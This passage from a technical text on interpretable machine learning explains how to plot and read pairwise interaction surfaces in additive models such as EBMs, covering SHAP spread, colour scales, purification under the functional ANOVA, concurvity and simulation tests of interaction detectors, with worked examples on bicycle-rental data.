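An analyst can also plot each observation at its own values of the two features and colour the point by the term's value there. Regions without data stay blank, so the reader can see both the term and where the data lie.

This display works badly for hour and working day because all 17,379 records land on 48 positions, about 360 to a position. Small random shifts would separate them, but the result would be a grainy heatmap. The display is more useful for continuous features, and best for coordinates, where the points form a recognizable map. Its weakness is that an isolated point is small and easy to overlook, even though its value may be among the most extreme in the plot.

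### SHAP scatterplots

A black-box model has no stored surfaces to draw. Analysts often plot a feature against its SHAP value instead, which is the share of each prediction that SHAP assigns to that feature. In an additive model without pairs, all records from 8 am have the same SHAP value for the hour, so the points form a curve. With pairwise terms they spread out vertically. If the features are independent and the surfaces are pure, the value is

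SHAP(hour) = f(hour) + ½ Σⱼ f(hour, xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the surfaces that include the hour. The factor of one half appears because SHAP divides each interaction equally between its two features. Two records from 8 am have the same first part, so any vertical distance between them comes from the sum. That is why vertical spread signals an interaction.

The plot does not show which feature is responsible, because each point shows only the total, which has seven parts in the pairwise bicycle model. One point may lie 50 rentals above another because of the working day, the temperature or several effects that partly cancel. Koike makes the same objection to SHAP plots of a black-box model for the Titanic data. Passengers with the same value of a feature had very different SHAP values, and the plots did not show why.

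Colouring the points by a second feature tests for one possible interaction at a time. If the working-day points lie above the others at 8 am and below them at 10 am, then the working day, or something correlated with it, interacts with the hour. Any spread that remains among points of one colour at the same hour must come from other features.

Because the interaction is divided equally between the two features, a plot of the hour's SHAP values can mislead readers about whether the prediction rises or falls, even when the points are coloured by working day. With the numbers in the table, the hour's SHAP value at 8 am is +185 on a working day and +1 on a day off, a gap of 184, which is half the difference between the two sliced curves. On a day off, the SHAP value then falls from +1 at 8 am to −28 at 10 am, while the prediction rises by 134 rentals. The missing 162 rentals appear in the plot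 for the working-day feature.

Spread can also come from sources other than interactions in the model. Versions of SHAP that account for correlations between features can produce spread even when the model is purely additive. Explaining a classifier's probabilities instead of its log-odds can also produce it, because features whose effects add on the log-odds scale interact on the probability scale.

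### Interaction surface or joint effect

Two heatmaps of the same feature pair can have the same title but show different things. An EBM's heatmap shows only the interaction surface. *VINE* (Britton, 2019), a paper on displaying interactions in black-box models, includes a partial dependence heatmap of temperature and hour for bicycle rentals, which also contains the main effects.

In the table, 10 am on a day off is +79 on the interaction surface but only +12 in the joint effect, and the +12 is the number to check against known rush hours. The joint effect also stays the same when purification moves averages between a surface and its two main effects.

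With an EBM, the analyst can compute the joint effect for each cell by adding three stored values. This avoids the unlikely feature combinations that partial dependence introduces.

A plot can show the prediction itself or its difference from the average prediction. Subtracting one constant from the whole plot preserves the differences between slices, but subtracting a different constant from each slice changes them. If days off had 50 fewer rentals than working days at every hour, centring the two hourly curves separately would remove that difference. For this reason, *Interpretability-by-Design* centres all curves of a feature together.

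### Colour scales and clipping

Interaction surfaces have positive and negative values, so a diverging colour scale suits them, with one colour above zero, another below it, and a neutral shade at zero. The scale's limits must be symmetric about zero to put the neutral shade there. If the scale runs from the lowest value to the highest, here −245 to +123, the neutral shade falls at −61 and a cell with no interaction looks positive.

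Early releases of the InterpretML software gave each heatmap its own colour range. In *Improve contrast of interaction heatmaps*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, the developers explain that bright colours led many users to overestimate interactions, and that some spent a long time on differences of about 0.05. The developers therefore switched to a single range for all plots, including main effects. The user who started the discussion objected that this left too little contrast to see real detail. For example, a surface that varies between −30 and +30 uses only a tenth of the colours on a scale from −300 to +300. The developers conceded that they might have gone too far and suggested one range for main effects and another for all the pairs. This two-range scheme seems the better default, because readers can still compare surfaces with one another.

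A single extreme cell, often one with few observations, can take up most of the colour scale. Clipping the scale restores contrast elsewhere but makes all values beyond the limits look equally extreme. With limits of ±100, the +123 and −245 at 8 am would have equally deep colours. Labelling the ends of the legend "100 or more" and "−100 or less" shows that the scale is clipped.

### Bin edges

The size of the grid cells affects what the surface shows. A cell covering 8 to 10 am would average the peak of the commute with the quieter period that follows and hide the change between them. An EBM can give each hour its own bin, because the 24 values fit within the 64 bins that a surface allows.

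For continuous features, InterpretML lets users choose bins that contain equal numbers of observations or bins of equal width. Equal-count bins are wider where data are scarce, so on an axis drawn to scale, the sparsest parts of the data get the largest blocks of colour. Drawing every bin at the same width avoids this but distorts the axis, which is a serious problem in a heatmap.

### Cells without data

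Each of the 48 cells for hour and working day contains plenty of records, so none needs masking. The grid for hour and temperature, with 64 temperature bins, has 1,536 cells and an average of about 11 records in each. Some of these cells are empty because the hottest temperatures never occur before dawn, but an EBM's trees assign values to them too, usually by extending a step from cells that do have data.

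An interaction surface's values can be arbitrary where data are sparse, and data are sparse over much more of a surface than of a curve. Radenovic and colleagues observed that the curves of neural additive models, which use a separate network for each feature, often diverged when they retrained the model on the same data, especially in sparse regions.

The simplest remedy is to count the observations in each cell and leave empty cells blank. A stricter mask also removes cells below a minimum count, which can hide a rare but real effect. Fading cells by count keeps them visible, but if the color scale is white at zero, a strong effect with few observations looks like a weak effect with many. Marking sparse cells with grey hatching, or plotting the counts in a second heatmap, avoids this confusion. A mask based on two features cannot show gaps in the data that involve a third.

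### What the software draws

The R package ebm, an interface to InterpretML's models, draws a pair as a plain heatmap. Its plotting code as of April 2025 (*R/plot.R*) shows error bars and bands by default for main effects but has no option to show them for pairs. The static heatmap doesn't show data density either. The code also sets no colour limits, so R fits the colours to the range of each surface, much as InterpretML's early releases did. The user can pass symmetric limits.

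The heatmap can also show bin edges in the wrong place. The code reduces each bin to its midpoint, and R's heatmap function then places cell borders halfway between neighbouring midpoints. This restores the true borders when the bins are equally wide. But if one bin runs from 0 to 1 and the next from 1 to 10, the midpoints are 0.5 and 5.5, and the border appears at 3 instead of 1, which would mislead anyone checking where an effect begins.

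Leaving out uncertainty matters more for surfaces than it would for curves. In the discussion of heatmap colours, the user tried separate ranges for main effects and pairs, with error estimates included. The range for pairs came out wider, which the user attributed to large errors on the interactions. The code in that discussion also shows that a fitted EBM stores standard deviations for each term's values, which analysts can draw as a second heatmap. By default, surface plots in the spline package mgcv also show contours for the surface shifted up and down by one standard error, and they leave out points too far from any observation.

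### Why no single heatmap gives the effect of the hour

Even a perfect picture of hour by working day covers only part of what the hour does in the pairwise model. Moving a record from 8 to 10 am changes its prediction by

[f(10) − f(8)] + Σⱼ [f(10, xⱼ) − f(8, xⱼ)]

The first bracket is the change in the hour's main effect, and the sum covers all seven surfaces. *Interpretability-by-Design* calculates the total for every record. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this total are −430 and −257 rentals on working days, and +54 and +215 on days off.

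The main effect changes by the same amount for every working-day record, and so does the surface for hour and working day. The 173-rental difference between −430 and −257 therefore comes entirely from the other six surfaces. A heatmap of the joint effect would show one number instead of that range.

The direction of this change is clear for nearly all records, but that is not true of every change. Between 6 pm and 11 pm, for example, the model's prediction falls every hour on 97% of working days but on only 78% of days off. A reader would have to combine eight terms for each record to find these percentages from the plots.

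A computer can do the combining by predicting rentals for each record at all 24 hours. Plotting one curve per record gives an individual conditional expectation plot. Britton points out that such plots become unreadable with many records because the curves cover one another. The analyst can instead draw only the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles, separately for working days and days off. These six lines show the whole effect of the hour and how much it varies, but they no longer show which features the variation comes from. They also depend on some unrealistic records. For example, moving a July afternoon to 3 am creates a night with an afternoon temperature.

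## Theory: why one model can show many different surfaces

The same pairwise-interaction model can be plotted in different ways without changing its predictions. Suppose we add a function of the hour to the bicycle model's surface for hour and working day, and subtract the same function from the main effect of the hour. Both plots change, but the two changes cancel in every prediction. Statisticians call such terms non-identifiable. More data cannot settle which version is right, because both make the same predictions and we can only check predictions against data.

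### Three versions of one function

*SCAN* (2026), a paper on neural additive models, gives a short example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The main effect of x₁ rises on the left and falls on the right. Lengerich and colleagues shift the zero point of both features, which gives a version with no main effects at all:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1

An auditor who looked only at the curve for x₁ could conclude that raising x₁ raises the prediction, lowers it or does nothing.

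Requiring every term to average zero does not remove this freedom. If both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the surface (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β) averages zero whenever αβ = −0.5. The main effect of x₁ is zero when α = 0.5 and β = −1, but a line with slope 0.5 when α = 1 and β = −0.5.

The joint effect is the same in every version, and so is the double difference, which compares four points at the corners of a rectangle:

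D = F(a′, b′) − F(a′, b) − F(a, b′) + F(a, b)

Any term that depends on only one feature cancels out of the double difference D. The three surfaces above, x₁x₂, x₁(x₂ + 2) and (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1), all have D = (a′ − a)(b′ − b). A reader can therefore rely on the double differences of any surface, but its slopes and peak positions may depend on which version is plotted.

### AND and OR

The smallest case has two features that are each 0 or 1. AND equals 1 only if both features are 1, and OR equals 1 if at least one of them is. If all four combinations are equally common, the constant for AND is its average, 0.25. The average is 0.5 when x₁ = 1 and 0 when x₁ = 0, so the main effect of x₁ is +0.25 or −0.25 respectively, and by symmetry x₂ has the same main effect. For OR, the constant is 0.75 and the main effects are again ±0.25. Each interaction surface is what remains after subtracting the constant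 and both main effects.

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | Constant and main effects | AND surface | OR | Constant and main effects | OR surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The interaction surfaces for AND and OR are both checkerboards with values of ±0.25, with opposite signs. Lengerich and colleagues call the two interactions identical, but their formulas give them opposite signs. The sign matters because, if the features were risk factors, AND would mean that the two together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and OR would mean that they do less.

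Without a rule for dividing the function into main effects and an interaction, AND and OR are easy to confuse, because AND = x₁ + x₂ − OR. The same predictions for AND can be plotted as an AND-shaped surface with flat main effects or as an upside-down OR-shaped surface with rising main effects.

### The functional ANOVA conditions

Lengerich and colleagues choose among the versions with the functional ANOVA. It needs a weight w for every cell of the grid, usually the share of the data in that cell. The interaction surface must then satisfy

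Σ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = 0, summing over xⱼ, for every value of xᵢ

and the same with the two features swapped. In other words, every row and every column of the heatmap has a weighted average of zero. The main effects must average zero as well, which makes the constant the average prediction.

These conditions are equivalent to hierarchical orthogonality, which means that the surface is uncorrelated with every function of xᵢ alone and every function of xⱼ alone. The best additive approximation to such a surface is therefore zero everywhere, and Lengerich and colleagues call what remains a pure interaction. Of all the versions of the surface, this one has the smallest variance.

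The rule is a convention that assigns to main effects whatever they can express. It helps readers, who find curves easier to read than heatmaps, but the resulting main effects may not match the underlying mechanism. For example, if a disease strikes only people with both of two genes, neither gene causes it alone, yet the functional ANOVA still gives each gene a main effect.

Lengerich and colleagues show that the way effects are divided between main effects and interactions can change how a study's results are read. A 2016 study had tested whether random forests detect interactions between genetic variants, using simulated outcomes with labels such as "interaction only" and "synergistic", and its results looked discouraging. After purification with equal weights, the interactions in these two designs were equally strong. Both designs also had main effects, but those in the synergistic design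 were three times as large. Lengerich and colleagues read the results more favourably, concluding that among interactions of equal strength, the forests were better at recovering those whose features also had strong main effects.

### The same function on different data

The conditions contain weights, so the answer depends on how the data are distributed. Suppose the function is still AND, but the two binary features usually agree, so that the cells (0, 0) and (1, 1) each hold 40% of the data and the other two each hold 10%.

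| | Constant | Main effects | Surface where the features agree | Surface where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, equal weights | 0.25 | ±0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| AND, weights 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.40 | ±0.25 | +0.10 | −0.40 |

In the second row, each slice of the surface averages 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0, as the conditions require. The double difference is 1 in both rows.

The main effects stay at ±0.25, but a simple average would give 0.4 for x₁ = 1, because AND now averages 0.8 in those cases and the constant is 0.4. Part of that 0.4 difference comes from x₂, which is usually 1 when x₁ is 1. With correlated features, the functional ANOVA has to solve for all the terms together instead of averaging for each one separately.

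Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, derive a formula for features with any number of categories and any dependence between them. For two binary features it reduces to a constant divided by the probability of the cell, with alternating signs:

fᵢⱼ(cell) = ± D / (p(cell) × S)

where S is the sum of 1/p over the four cells. Here S = 2.5 + 2.5 + 10 + 10 = 25, so the surface is 1/(0.4 × 25) = 0.1 in the common cells and −1/(0.1 × 25) = −0.4 in the rare ones.

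The formula implies that the rarest combinations have the largest values on a pure surface, so the strongest colour in a heatmap will often fall where the data are thinnest. A stronger colour there does not make the interaction more important overall. In the example, the largest value grew from 0.25 to 0.40, but the standard deviation of the surface over the data fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

Continuous features behave the same way. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, works out the parts of a product x₁x₂ of two normally distributed features with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each feature has the main effect

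f(x) = ρ/(1 + ρ²) × (x² − 1)

which is zero only if the features are uncorrelated. This is the quadratic curve that Hu and colleagues warned of when they discussed fitting in stages. From Bénard's formulas, the pure interaction's share of the variance of x₁x₂ is ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))². That is 100% at ρ = 0, 36% at ρ = 0.5 and about 1% at ρ = 0.9. With strongly correlated features, then, a model can multiply two features together and still have an almost blank interaction surface.

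### The purification algorithm

Lengerich and colleagues reach the pure version by moving averages out of the surfaces. For one surface the steps are:

1. Compute the weighted average of each row, subtract it from the row, and add it to the main effect of the feature that defines the rows.
2. Do the same with the columns and the other main effect.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
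4. Move the average of each main effect into the constant.

Each step subtracts a number in one place and adds it in another, so no prediction changes. If a model has terms with three or more features, the algorithm starts with the terms that have the most features and works down to those with fewer.

The next table follows the AND function with weights 0.4 and 0.1, starting from a model whose interaction surface contains the whole function. The last two columns give the change in each main effect as its input goes from 0 to 1.

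| After | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Step in x₁ | Step in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Columns | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.64 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Rows | 0.06 | −0.26 | −0.54 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Columns | 0.12 | −0.31 | −0.49 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Limit | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Subtracting the column averages changes the row averages, so the algorithm has to return to the rows. If it stopped after one round, x₁ would have a main effect two and a half times as large as that of x₂, only because the rows came first. InterpretML's *purify* function, which implements the algorithm, processes the features in random order by default, so that the same one does not always come first. It stops when the surface meets a chosen tolerance or stops improving.

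Lengerich and colleagues prove that one round is enough if the weights are equal along the rows or the columns. For other weights, they state that the remaining impurity at least halves with each iteration, but this bound fails when the dependence is strong. In a symmetric two-by-two table with correlation r, each pass over the rows or the columns leaves a fraction r of the impurity. In the table above r is 0.6. At r = 0.9, it would take 44 passes to bring the impurity down to 1%, where halving would need seven. The algorithm still converges, and each pass takes little computation. In their tests, nearly all of the movement happened in the first iteration, but they drew the weights at random for each cell, so those tests provide little evidence about strongly correlated features.

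Purification is also linear, so purifying the 14 models inside an EBM and then averaging them gives the same surfaces as averaging first and then purifying, provided the weights are the same throughout.

To reach the same goal, Hu and colleagues instead fit an additive model of two spline curves to the surface's values, subtract the curves from the surface and add them to the main effects. The corrections are smooth, but they remove only the part of the surface that the splines can represent.

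### Which weights?

Lengerich and colleagues argue that the correct weights are the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows. They compare three substitutes:

- **Uniform** weights treat every cell alike, including cells that hold no data.
- **Empirical** weights are the shares of the training data in each cell.
- **Laplace** weights add the two, which amounts to placing some imaginary observations in every cell.

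The choice of weights matters most when a combination is missing from the data. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 400 have neither of two risk factors, 300 have only the first, 300 have only the second, and nobody has both. The model still stores a prediction for patients with both factors, so it has a double difference D. With uniform weights, the surface is a checkerboard of ±D/4. With empirical weights, the main effects account for all three groups that exist, so the surface is zero for every patient and D in the empty cell. Laplace weights with one imaginary patient per cell give nearly the same surface, with 99% of D in the empty cell. Depending on the weights, the same model can therefore appear to have a moderate interaction that affects every patient or a strong one that affects nobody in the data.

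Several recent papers, including *SCAN* and Cheon, Joo and Lee's (2026) *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, instead use the product of the features' separate distributions as weights. The features are independent under these weights, so plain averages give the answer without iteration. In the example with weights 0.4 and 0.1, each feature is 1 half of the time, so the product assigns 0.25 to each cell and the surface is ±0.25 again. The drawback is that feature combinations that are rare or impossible in the data still receive the full weight given by the product. As Cheon and colleagues note, the parts can also be correlated on the real data, so their shares of the variance need not add up to 100%.

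*Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) states that the decomposition depends on the chosen distribution, and uses the empirical one. That is a sensible default for describing a model on the people it was trained on, but it makes comparisons awkward. If two hospitals use the same model but their patients differ, empirical weights will give the hospitals different surfaces. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that using such decompositions to explain why outcomes differ can lead to errors. An analyst who compares groups should use the same weights for every group and publish them with the plots.

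### COMPAS risk scores and MIMIC-III deaths

Lengerich and colleagues tested how much purification changes two kinds of pairwise model in practice. The first used depth-two trees from XGBoost, a general boosting program, and was fitted without any step to keep main effects out of the surfaces. The second was the GA2M from the InterpretML software, whose two-stage fitting leaves less of the main effects in the surfaces for purification to move.

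COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail decisions to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica published scores and outcomes for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and analysts have disagreed since then about whether the score is biased. Lengerich and colleagues trained models to imitate the score and to predict actual reoffending. Purification changed the main effects considerably. Many of the main effects that XGBoost learned directly had the opposite sign to those of the additive models and the purified pairwise models, which largely agreed with one another. An auditor using the unpurified plots to check whether a characteristic raises the score could have reached the wrong conclusion.

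The paper's account of this experiment is unclear on two points. It uses the label "XGB" for the bars with the opposite signs, but elsewhere "XGB" means a model without any pairs. Purification could not have changed the signs in such a model, so some of the contrast may come from comparing different models rather than one model before and after purification. The paper also reports in one place that the choice of weights occasionally changed a sign, and in another that it changed the strength of the effects but not their signs. The algebra alone shows that unpurified main effects can mislead, but it is less clear how often the choice of weights reverses a conclusion about COMPAS.

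The task was to predict death during the hospital stay from MIMIC-III's records of intensive care patients. Purification did not visibly change the GA2M's curve for age, but it noticeably changed the XGBoost model's curve, and the result depended on the weights. Blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure of kidney function, appeared in many interactions, and purification changed its curve significantly even in the GA2M. At values near 50, different weights gave curves that a doctor might interpret differently. Fitting in two stages therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

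Some curves were also rougher after purification. The predictions had not changed, so the roughness must already have been in the surfaces, where it is harder to notice. Purification added each surface's row averages to the curve, and the small irregularities from many surfaces accumulated. Lengerich and colleagues infer that tree-based models estimate interactions with a lot of noise, and suggest that constraining the surfaces could make the models more accurate. Their early attempts to simplify the curves after purification sometimes improved accuracy slightly. If a curve is jagged after purification, the surfaces that share its feature may be noisy.

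### Concurvity

Purification settles how an effect is divided between a surface and its two main effects, but not how it is divided among features that can substitute for one another. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) describes the main effect in a purified EBM as the "sole and total contribution" of its feature, which is too strong when other features carry the same information.

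The general name for this problem is concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, define it as the case where some function of one feature is approximately a sum of functions of the others:

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ hⱼ(xⱼ), summing over the other features j

An analyst can then add any multiple of hᵢ to the curve for xᵢ, subtract the same multiple of each hⱼ from the curve for xⱼ, and leave the predictions on the data almost unchanged. Ordinary correlation is the special case where these functions are straight lines.

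Zhang and colleagues give an example with seven simulated features. The outcome depends on X₁, X₅ and X₆, but X₅ is the square of X₃ plus a little noise. Neural additive models had an average error of 0.528 with the three correct features and 0.539 with X₃ in place of X₅. Both were close to the best possible, since the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5. A reader who saw only one of the models would therefore reach a conclusion about which features matter that depended on which model it was.

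*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes penalizing correlation between the values of different terms during training. In the seven-feature example, this picked out the three correct features, but so did an ordinary penalty on the size of the terms. Zhang and colleagues object that if two features are identical, the correlation penalty makes the model choose one arbitrarily. They also show that uncorrelated terms can still depend on each other. In a test with the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ and a correlation of 0.9 between the features, a stronger penalty reduced the correlation between the two curves, but they remained nonlinearly dependent. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several models that predict about equally well instead of one.

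Bénard found a related fault in EBMs. The test used six features, each correlated at 0.5 with every other, and an outcome that ignored two of them. The EBM recovered the relevant terms accurately but also gave the two irrelevant features curves that were not flat. The combined squared error of these two curves barely fell with more data, from 0.029 with 10,000 observations to 0.025 with 40,000. Bénard's own method, TreeHFD, decomposes an ordinary boosted model by least squares under the zero-average conditions, and its error on the same features fell from 0.0020 to 0.0006. The EBM's false curves were small compared with the variance of the outcome, which was above 4, but an analyst could not tell from the plot that they were false. In a separate test on 81 features of superconducting materials, Bénard fitted each method to two halves of the data. The EBM's curve for one feature differed between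 the halves, while TreeHFD's was stable, but Bénard chose that feature and showed no others.

### When is the decomposition unique?

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition for independent features in 1948, and Charles Stone and Giles Hooker later extended it to dependent ones. The extension needs some guarantee that the data do not leave parts of the plane empty. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires the joint density to stay above a fixed fraction of what it would be if the features were independent. As that fraction shrinks, the proof does less to rule out large terms that cancel one another. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) replaces the density condition with milder ones. One is that no group of features may be an exact function of another group, as a total is of its parts.

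Two papers from 2026 construct the unique answer rather than only proving that it exists. Ferrere and colleagues use the exact formula for categorical features to show what happens when combinations are missing from the data. If two binary features are always equal, a model that uses only the first and a model that uses only the second are the same function on the data. If one of the four combinations never occurs, the constant and the two main effects can reproduce any values in the other three, so the interaction is redundant. Their algorithm resolves such ties by adding main effects before pairs and skipping any term that contributes nothing new. They stress that the ambiguity comes from the data and affects every additive model fitted to them.

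For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) builds each pure term from a list of polynomials divided by the density of that term's features. The division serves the same purpose as dividing by the cell probability in the binary case. The paper proves that every function has exactly one such representation if the features fill a rectangular box and the density never approaches zero inside it. House coordinates violate this condition when the map includes sea or desert.

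Ferrere and colleagues give no result on how quickly the estimated terms approach the true ones as the data grow, which they call the main limitation of their work. Their experiments give a rough idea of the error. An exact method would reproduce all of an EBM's variation, because an EBM contains only main effects and pairs. Their simple estimator reproduced between 89% and 99% of it on the four datasets where the estimator included pairs.

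These theorems also assume that the function is known. Purification can treat the EBM's stored grid as that function and compute its pure version exactly. But the stored values can be arbitrary where data are sparse, which is most of the grid when two features are nearly identical. Although the decomposition of a given grid is unique, a refit could produce different values in those sparse regions.

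### Purification and evidence for an interaction

Purification changes how a model's predictions are divided among its terms, but not the predictions themselves. If the model has learned something false, the purified plots will show it more clearly, which can be useful. In a model of Californian house prices, purification also removed a spurious peak in the Pacific Ocean that came from how the terms had divided up the coast. But it cannot make a poor model more accurate or smooth a noisy one.

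A pure surface also does not show that an interaction exists in the world. Suppose that an outcome is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that a model stores the average of 100 observations in each cell of a two-by-two table. The double difference of the four averages has a standard deviation of 0.2, so purification with equal weights will typically leave a checkerboard of about ±0.05. This pattern is only noise, but it satisfies every condition of the functional ANOVA. An interaction can also depend on the choice of scale described earlier, since one that is pure in dollars may vanish in logarithms.

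Evidence that an interaction is real has to come from outside the fitted model. Gao and Sun look for it in independent data by fitting one model to a discovery part of the dataset and another to a confirmation part. They then remove the main effects from each model's table for a pair of features and measure how much of the discovery pattern reappears in the confirmation table. A checkerboard made of noise should reappear only by chance, but a pattern caused by a missing feature would reappear because the feature is missing from both parts.

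## Simulations: do the methods find interactions that are really there?

In a simulation, the researcher writes the formula that generates the data, and so knows which features interact. Comparing the fitted model with that formula shows how many true pairs a method finds and how many false ones it adds.

### The first tests of FAST

In 2013, Lou and colleagues tested FAST, the quick quadrant test for ranking pairs, on 10,000 points from a function of ten features:

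F = π^(x₁x₂) √(2x₃) − arcsin(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀) √(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇

Eleven of the 45 pairs interact: the three pairs among x₁, x₂ and x₃, the six among x₇ to x₁₀, and (x₃, x₅) and (x₂, x₇). FAST ranked ten of them at the top but placed a pair that does not interact, (x₁, x₇), above the eleventh, (x₈, x₁₀). Two far slower methods, Grove and significance tests on spline surfaces, ranked all eleven above all the other pairs.

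The missed pair, (x₈, x₁₀), is very weak. Both features vary only between 0.6 and 1. The double difference across that range, averaged over the other features, is about 0.06 in size, compared with about 2 for (x₁, x₂). A reader of the plots would lose little if this pair were missing.

A second test used randomly generated functions, each a sum of terms of one, two or more features. It scored each ranking by average precision, which takes the share of true pairs among those ranked down to each true pair and averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1. With 10 features, 25 terms and a million observations, FAST usually scored 1. With 100 features and 1,000 terms, it needed about a million observations to score above 0.7, and it did poorly when there were fewer observations than pairs. This is a hard test, since roughly a quarter of the 4,950 pairs interact, so a random ranking would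 score about 0.26. Still, an analyst with 100 features and 10,000 rows should expect some false pairs near the top of the list.

### Correlated features and surrogate pairs

The ten-feature function does not include x₆, so x₆ cannot interact with anything. Lou and colleagues correlated it with x₁, at 0.5 in one dataset and 0.95 in another, and gave the model FAST's top 20 pairs. At least nine of the 20 had to be false. One false pair was (x₂, x₆), a surrogate for the true pair (x₁, x₂). The weight of the (x₂, x₆) surface, measured by its standard deviation, fell quickly as boosting continued.

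The surrogate presumably lost weight because the true pair was also in the model and fitted the residuals better. That protection disappears if surrogates fill the list and keep a true pair out, which happened when Hu and colleagues compared FAST with the tree-based ranking in GAMI-Tree. Their simulated data have 30 normally distributed features. Ten of them matter, ten more are correlated with those ten, and the last ten are irrelevant. All the functions contain the same main effects:

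x₁ + … + x₅ + 0.5(x₆² + x₇² + x₈²) + max(x₉, 0) + max(x₁₀, 0)

They differ in the interactions:

- Function 1 adds 0.2xⱼxₖ for all 45 pairs of the ten features.
- Function 2 adds eight interactions of different shapes, including 0.25x₁x₂ and a term that equals x₇ + x₈ but never goes below −1 or above 0.
- Function 3 adds 0.25x₁²x₂² + 2 max(x₃ − 0.5, 0) max(x₄ − 0.5, 0) + 0.5 sin(πx₅) sin(πx₆) + 0.5 sin(π(x₇ + x₈)).

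The table gives the results when the correlation between features is 0.5. The errors are mean squared errors on test data, and the noise alone contributes 0.25. Half of the observations were used for training.

| Function | True pairs | Missed by the EBM | EBM error, 50,000 observations | EBM error, 500,000 | GAMI-Tree error, 50,000 | GAMI-Tree error, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.690 | 0.318 | 0.270 |
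| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.413 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.505 | 0.461 | 0.286 | 0.271 |

In function 2, FAST missed the two terms listed above because surrogates for the six stronger interactions ranked higher, and it still missed them with ten times as much data. GAMI-Tree also missed them in its first round. After it had fitted the six strong interactions, their surrogates explained nothing more, and the two missing pairs ranked highest in the second round.

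In function 3, FAST missed both sine terms, although the model had room for ten pairs and only four pairs truly interacted. The sine waves change direction too often for FAST's four-quadrant approximation to capture. GAMI-Net, which also relies on FAST, missed them even with 50,000 observations and uncorrelated features.

Finding the right pairs does not guarantee an accurate model. On function 1 with correlated predictors, the EBM found all 45 pairs, but its error was more than twice that of GAMI-Tree. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the EBM keeping its main effects fixed while it fits the interactions. When the predictors were uncorrelated, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.320 and 0.307 for the smaller sample.

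These results come from the developers of GAMI-Tree, who included the sine terms because they expected FAST to perform poorly on them. The results also predate the greedy steps and smoothing in current EBMs. But the EBM still freezes its main effects and ranks pairs only once, so both weaknesses probably remain.

### Interactions injected into real data

Simulated features tend to be tidier than real ones. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2019) keeps the features of three real datasets, on Californian house prices, bicycle rentals and the energy efficiency of buildings, and changes only the outcomes. Its method trains a neural network with a probability distribution for each weight, so every interaction score comes with an interval.

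The score starts from the mixed second derivative of the network's prediction, which is the double difference for very small steps. The method then has to combine the values from all the observations into one number, and there are three ways to do it:

- Averaging the absolute values keeps every interaction but also adds up the noise.
- Taking the absolute value of the average cancels the noise, but also cancels interactions that are positive in one region and negative in another.
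- Grouping similar observations, averaging within each group and then combining the absolute group averages is a compromise.

To count false positives, Cui and colleagues shuffled the outcomes 500 times in each dataset, which breaks every link between features and outcome. Any pair whose 95% interval excluded zero was then a false positive, and the ideal rate would be 5%. The grouped score had a false positive rate of 9.7% on the Californian data, 4.2% on the bicycle data and 5.1% on the energy data. Averaging absolute values gave 100%, 21% and 8.9%. Averaging first gave less than 2% on all three, but that score failed to detect the interaction between hour and working day in the real bicycle data.

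Shuffling removes the main effects as well as the interactions, so the test measures how often noise produces a false interaction. It doesn't measure how often a surrogate or a poorly fitted main effect produces one, and those errors are more worrying on real data.

In a separate experiment, Cui and colleagues added one artificial interaction at a time (a product, an exponential or a ratio) without shuffling the outcomes. The interaction was between the numbers of rooms and households in the Californian data, and between temperature and wind speed in the bicycle data. They raised its strength step by step and recorded how high each method ranked the pair. Their method was the best or tied for best on these two datasets, even with the averaging-first score, the weakest of the three scores at detecting complex interactions. On the energy data, which had only about 600 observations, SHAP interaction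 scores and a linear model with product terms did better.

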